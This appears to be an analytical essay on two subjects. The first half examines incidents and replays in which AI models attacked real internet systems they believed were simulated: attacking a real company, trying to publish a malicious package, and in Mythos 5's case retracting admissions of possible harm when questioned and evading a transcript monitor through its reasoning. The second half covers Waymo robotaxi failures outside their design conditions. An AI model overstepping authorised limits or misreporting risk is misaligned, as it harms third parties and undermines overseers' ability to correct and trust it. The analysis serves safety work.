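| Opus 4.7 | Added a record of the company's registration | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the site forbidding access | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note forbidding access | 0% |
| Internal model | Nothing | 94.5% |
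| Internal model | Inserted "this is real" into its reasoning | 0% |

The internal model fits the recognition account best. Once its own reasoning stated that the target was real, it always stopped. But recognising the company's name in the ordinary way led it to stop in only 5.5% of replays, so its good behaviour in the original run was partly luck. If every ten actions had the same independent 5.5% chance of stopping it, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If the same line of reasoning kept it going each time, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

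Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, so more evidence of this made no difference. It lacked a reason to doubt that it had permission. Most of the runs that continued after the notice involved only reading, such as browsing public pages.

Mythos 5 was the hardest model to stop. With more signs that the system was real, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it carried on just as often. It stopped publishing the package by its original route only when told explicitly that it had reached a live host on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

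Training may explain part of the error. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this biases its models towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 training episodes were simulated, and the model sees a clue that is 50 times as likely on the real internet. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the setting is real is

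0.001 × 50 / (0.001 × 50 + 0.999) ≈ 0.05.

So a model that started with this belief could reasonably dismiss the first clue. But a second independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability to about 71%, and Mythos 5 saw far more than two. Its clues weren't all independent, but a strong starting belief is still a poor explanation for a run of over 1,800 actions.

At one stage in the replays, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%, which should have been enough to stop it. If success in a simulation is worth 1 and an attack on a real system does harm H, going ahead is worthwhile only if 0.95 × 1 is greater than 0.05 × H, so H must be below 19. It's hard to see how spreading malicious software could be less than 19 times as bad as passing a test is good. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding despite the 5%, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less.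 It also pointed out that its next step, registering an account, was not itself harmful.

This was part of a pattern. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time. It acknowledged possible effects on real systems most often shortly after it had committed to publishing the package, in up to 88% of its answers. By about 180 actions later, the figure had fallen to about 15%. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described the question as a private note, and in 13% otherwise.

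A reminder about the limits of the exercise lost much of its effect within three turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's continued activity creates momentum, and it saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it analysed in depth.

A separate incident also suggests that the misconfiguration was not the only cause. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

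This suggests that the false information started the incidents, but that being better at recognising real targets wouldn't have been enough to prevent the worst of them. Opus 4.7 recognised the real company and attacked it anyway, and Mythos 5 needed near certainty before it would stop. There is less evidence of poor judgement in the internal model, which consistently stopped when it accepted that its target was real.

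The replays have limits. Each one starts from a transcript that already contains the model's earlier actions, which may make the model more likely to continue. Another Claude model simulated the network's responses in the longer replays, and language models classified most of the results. Anthropic also looked for signs of hidden doubt in the models' internal activity, but considers this evidence only weakly suggestive. Anthropic was also assessing its own models. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's staff.

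### Testing newer models in a simulation

Anthropic built a new exercise that could be solved only by going outside the stated limits, and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. But when Opus 5 continued the internal model's transcript from the point where the attacks began, it backed away less often than the internal model did.

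The new exercise can't fully answer the question that the incidents raised. In every run with severe harm, the model had correctly concluded that at least some part of its surroundings was fake. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that behaves badly only when it correctly recognises a simulation, which would be harmless on a real network, from one that assumes too readily that it's in a simulation, which would be dangerous there. Researchers could separate them by checking how often each model mistakes a real system for a simulation, but that needs a setting where such mistakes can't hurt anyone.

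### Changes to tests, instructions and training

Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations while it strengthened them, and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It now asks partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to isolate their tests from the internet by default and to verify the isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, after telling it to stop and report if it succeeds.

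The instructions changed too. Every prompt should list the permitted targets and actions, and phrase limits as commands instead of descriptions. If someone leaves a connection open, "You should not access the internet" still applies, but "You do not have internet access" becomes false, and the model may then treat whatever it finds online as part of the exercise. The replays support this change, since a clear prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 when evidence about the real world did not. However, Mythos 5 responded only briefly to reminders, which suggests that a rule at the start of a long run may not be enough.

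Anthropic also built a monitor that blocks an attempted escape or unexpected internet access before the action takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But for the internal model, the monitor needed the reasoning, because the harm wasn't obvious from the actions alone. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning might catch both kinds of case, but with more false alarms.

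Anthropic is expanding a set of training environments that make a task impossible and reward the model only for accepting that it can't be done. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of these environments and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it, a decision it now calls a mistake.

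A later comparison supports this judgement. Anthropic took a checkpoint from partway through Mythos 5's training and continued training it on a broader set of these environments. In simulated tests, the resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

Evaluators should also confirm that a challenge is solvable before they begin, because an agent that can't reach its target tends to look for other targets. That check would probably have missed the problem with the internal model, whose target shut down partway through, and with the early Opus 4.6 model, which disabled its own target, so both also needed a way to stop. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with a working command for abandoning a broken task and a promise of no penalty for using it, the model used the command every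 time, within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

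## Robotaxis beyond the conditions they were prepared for

A language model can use a single command to hand back a task it can't finish, but a driverless taxi that can't continue is still in traffic, and where it stops affects everyone behind it. Its engineers therefore have to decide beforehand where it may drive and what it will do when it can't go on.

The *operational design domain* (ODD) of an automated driving system is the set of conditions it is designed to work in, such as an area, certain types of road and a range of weather. A car can leave its ODD while following its planned route if fog comes down or a road crew closes the lane ahead. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls for a *minimal risk condition* in such cases. This is a stable state, usually a stop, that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip can't continue. A level 3 system may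 rely on a person to take over, while a level 4 system has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself.

People disagree about how safe that stop must be. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum safety requirement to the concept. He says that a car arguably belongs in level 3 if it waits for remote help by pausing in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't pause.

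Alphabet's Waymo is the leading robotaxi company in the United States. It had 4,488 driverless vehicles in November 2026, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). When Waymo issues a recall, which is usually a software update to its own cars, it has to explain why to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. These reports are the most detailed accounts of Waymo's failures, but Waymo writes them itself. They also don't separate the trained parts of the driving system from the hand-written ones, so a failure may not come from a learned policy.

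The right fix depends on where the failure arose. A car may not detect that conditions have changed, or it may detect the change and respond wrongly. A fallback that works well for one car can also fail when hundreds of cars use it at once.

### When every car asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic signals along major roads. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm a decision before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

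The cars had detected the dark signals and had a sensible rule for crossing them. The fallback failed because staff couldn't answer as fast as the cars asked. Suppose, for illustration, that the fleet sends 90 requests a minute and staff can answer 60. The backlog grows by 30 a minute, so after 20 minutes 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait 600 / 60 = 10 minutes. In general, if λ requests arrive each minute and staff answer μ of them, with λ greater than μ, a car that asks after t minutes waits

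W = (λ/μ − 1) · t

minutes. The same staff would have twice the capacity they needed on a day with 30 requests a minute. If the power came back after 20 minutes and requests fell to 30 a minute, the queue would still take another 20 minutes to clear.

On most days, cars get into difficulty at different times and for unrelated reasons, so a small team can serve a large fleet. In a blackout, they all need help at once for the same reason. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. The game agents that learned when to ask for help received a fixed penalty per request, but in a blackout the wait for help grows with the number of other cars asking.

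Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith offered others that he labelled as speculation. The outage might have cut the cars' wireless links, or the cars might have rejected everything the remote staff recommended. He also suggested that companies may be bad at sorting and assigning requests when they get too many, which could make delays much worse than a staff shortage alone would. Pictures from that day showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If five cars are stuck in a line and the front car asks for help last, staff who answer requests in the order they arrive will help the four cars behind it first, but none of them can move until the front car does.

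Waymo's main change was to give its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. In the example, halving the requests from 90 to 45 a minute would prevent the queue, since staff can answer 60. But staff would check fewer crossings. If one crossing in 1,000 would go wrong without a check, 7,000 crossings would include about seven such errors. Judging the trade-off requires knowing how often the remote staff had changed a car's decision, which Waymo doesn't report.

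The overload was foreseeable. Smith and Matt Wansley had called for emergency plans that covered overwhelmed remote staff and lost communications, and in late 2024 a federal advisory committee had recommended planning for emergencies.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. This happened in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles as a result. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads.

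The car detected the water but responded wrongly, so better detection would not have corrected this. Slowing down for a puddle delays the car by a few seconds, but slowing down for a flood without stopping still takes the car into deep water.

Waymo narrowed the permitted scope of operation the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. This was an interim measure, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. In its reply, NHTSA required an amended report describing the remedy.

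The limits had applied to the whole affected fleet since 20 April, but they don't seem to have been enough. In May, Waymo paused its service in Atlanta and in Texas because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo opened freeway trips to paying customers in 2025. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, the preparation included more than a year of trips with employees and guests, and millions of miles of tests on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation.

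Thirteen Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in April and May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. Crews had planned this work in advance, so better information about closures could have kept the cars away. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's awareness of closures and its response to them.

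On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into freeway lanes where crews were working. Waymo says the system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

In Phoenix, the cars entered closures because they failed to detect them. In at least some of the Bay Area entries, the car may have detected the closure but responded wrongly, for example by moving into a coned-off lane to get away from a hazard. Measures that help cars recognise closures would do little to prevent such entries.

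The events also came in clusters, with five cars making the mistake on one day and seven on another. A closure that misleads one car is likely to mislead others running the same software. When a human driver misreads a sign, the driver behind is no more likely to misread it, except perhaps by following the first driver's example.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. Between 16 and 29 June, all its driverless cars received a software update. The update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. This last change addresses a problem that a passenger, Elliot Slade, described to CBS News. He said his robotaxi had sped up in a construction zone in May despite the signs, the lights and police in the distance.

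Waymo also made more remote help available to cars that enter a construction zone. That seems sensible for a single car, but if seven cars enter on the same day, some of them may need help at the same time, as the cars did in the blackout.

Freeway trips resumed from 25 June, and the problem returned in the autumn. Rivers reports that Waymo's later recall filing, 26E086, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. In one event, three cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates it to 5 November.

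On 6 November, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass police who were making a *traffic break*. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars with their lights on zigzag slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, for example while someone clears debris from the road ahead. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. It must have detected the police cars as objects, since it was trying to get round them, but it apparently didn't recognise their movements as an instruction to stay behind.

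On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after the corrective measures that followed the events in May. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in other states too, but it is continuing tests with specialists behind the wheel.

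On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls that each appear to cover the whole fleet. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem. Until it has one, the cars stay off freeways.

### An officer hidden from view

The other recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* summarises filing 26E087, which describes a collision on 8 May 2026. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. An NHTSA crash report that probably covers the same event places it in Austin, at 8 mph, with property damage but no reported injuries.

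The car had detected the officer and at first responded correctly. The officer's order still applied after the officer disappeared from view, but a policy that acts only on what is currently visible will then drive on.

To avoid the error, a car has to store the last instruction and have a rule for when it expires. If the instruction expires after five seconds, a passing lorry can cause the same mistake, but if it never expires, the car may block the intersection after the officer has left. Waymo began installing an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November.

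### School buses and a software update

Outside conditions changed in all the cases so far. With school buses, Waymo's own software update caused the trouble.

Drivers have to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus but started moving again too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a feature that keeps cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The feature could treat a waiting car as blocking the bus and move it out of the way.

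The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem. A release dated 20 August, which most cars received in mid-September, changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. The new predictions led the system to treat the car as being in the way when it should have waited. The update was a distribution shift for the older feature because its inputs now came from a different predictor, even though the streets and buses were the same. A monitor that looked for unfamiliar scenes would probably have missed the shift, but comparing the old and new software on recorded bus stops might have found it.

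Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case of a car improperly passing a school bus on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such cases. Between 5 and 17 November, they installed a fix so that the cars no longer prioritised getting out of the way over waiting for the bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour. Its Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses improperly before deciding in December to recall 3,067 vehicles.

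Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at certain times, as requested in a letter that documented 19 violations in Austin. This would have been a fairly easy way to narrow the operational design domain (ODD) by time of day, because school buses run on a timetable.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had stopped the violations. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when the fix was supposed to be complete.

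The fix may still have had an effect. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix had lasted nearly twelve months when the inquiry opened. If 40% of the incidents happened in the first period and 60% in the second, the monthly rate fell by about three-quarters. School holidays and changes in the number of cars make that calculation rough. But the later incidents show that some cause remained. The fix removed one reason for driving off, but a car may also pass a bus for other reasons, such as failing to recognise the stop arm.

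### Narrowing the permitted conditions

Waymo's restrictions on where and when its cars may drive can be judged with a simple product. For each mile driven,

risk = P(the car meets the condition) × P(harm, if it meets the condition)

Map and weather limits reduce how often cars meet hazards such as floods, while better software makes each encounter less dangerous. If a limit keeps cars away from 80% of floods, the remaining 20% are as dangerous as before. Fleet growth can also offset the reduction in encounters. If a limit halves the number of floods each car meets and the fleet then doubles, the fleet as a whole meets as many floods as before.

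Restricting where robotaxis drive is much faster than correcting their software. Waymo restricted driving near possible floods on the day of the event, without having to know how to correct the car's response. Its completed software updates took 56 days for school buses, 79 days for construction zones and 182 days for officers' signals, counting from the first known event. Two of the three problems then came back in some form. When the fault isn't understood, a quick restriction is better than leaving the cars on the road as they are.

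A limit works only if someone can tell when it applies. A forecast can identify a city at risk of flooding but may miss the one underpass where a drain is blocked, and a list of planned lane closures won't include one that a crew sets up after a crash. The cars were bad at recognising closed lanes, so they could not reliably follow a rule to avoid them. They can follow a ban on all freeways, because a car can always tell from its map whether it is on one, but the ban also excludes a great many miles that they could have driven safely.

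Freeways had cut some journey times by as much as half, so passengers may lose considerable time without them. The cars also spend more time on city streets, which have more pedestrians and intersections. The restriction certainly protects people who work on freeways, but whether it reduces the total risk depends on how safely the cars drive on city streets.

### What a crash average leaves out

Waymo claims that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and says that it uses statistically comparable human benchmarks. The claim could well be right, but there is less independent evidence for it.

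An L.A. Times analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026). This is a comparison with Waymo's own past, not with human drivers. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had put more cars on the road, so the rate could still have fallen.

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation whose findings include disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Crash figures leave out these problems, even though a robotaxi that delays an ambulance can do serious harm.

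Even a correct average says little about rare conditions. Suppose Waymo's crash rate is 95% below the human rate on 99.9% of its miles, but ten times the human rate on the remaining 0.1%, where lanes are closed or roads are flooded. To keep the sum simple, let the human rate be 1 in both conditions. Waymo's overall rate is then

0.999 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.06

or 94% below the human rate. The average barely registers a tenfold increase in danger in the rare conditions. If Waymo then excludes those conditions from its ODD, the figure returns to 95%, although the cars have not become any better at driving. A fair comparison also has to leave out the miles that people drive in conditions where robotaxis don't operate.

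Rare conditions also provide little data. Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles without a driver by the time of the blackout. If 0.1% of those miles had been in construction zones, that would be about 100,000 miles. Even with no crashes in those miles, the upper 95% confidence limit on the crash rate would be about 3 per 100,000 miles, or one every 33,000 miles. At that rate, someone who drove 11,000 miles a year would crash about every three years.

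The same caution applies to the statement that none of the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused a collision. If the incidents were independent, this record would be compatible with a collision risk as high as 24% per incident (0.76¹¹ ≈ 0.05). Several happened on the same day, so they weren't fully independent, which makes the record even weaker evidence of safety.

The California DMV may have been right to ban Waymo's cars from freeways even if they are much safer than human drivers on average, because the people most exposed to closed-lane incidents are road workers, who gain little from a low crash rate elsewhere in the city.

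Failures per encounter would be more informative than crashes per mile. For the blackout, Waymo reported how many dark signals its cars had crossed. For the spring construction zones, its recall report says that cars drove into 13 zones but not how many they handled correctly. Thirteen failures would be a rate of 1% if the cars had encountered 1,300 zones, but 0.01% if they had encountered 130,000.
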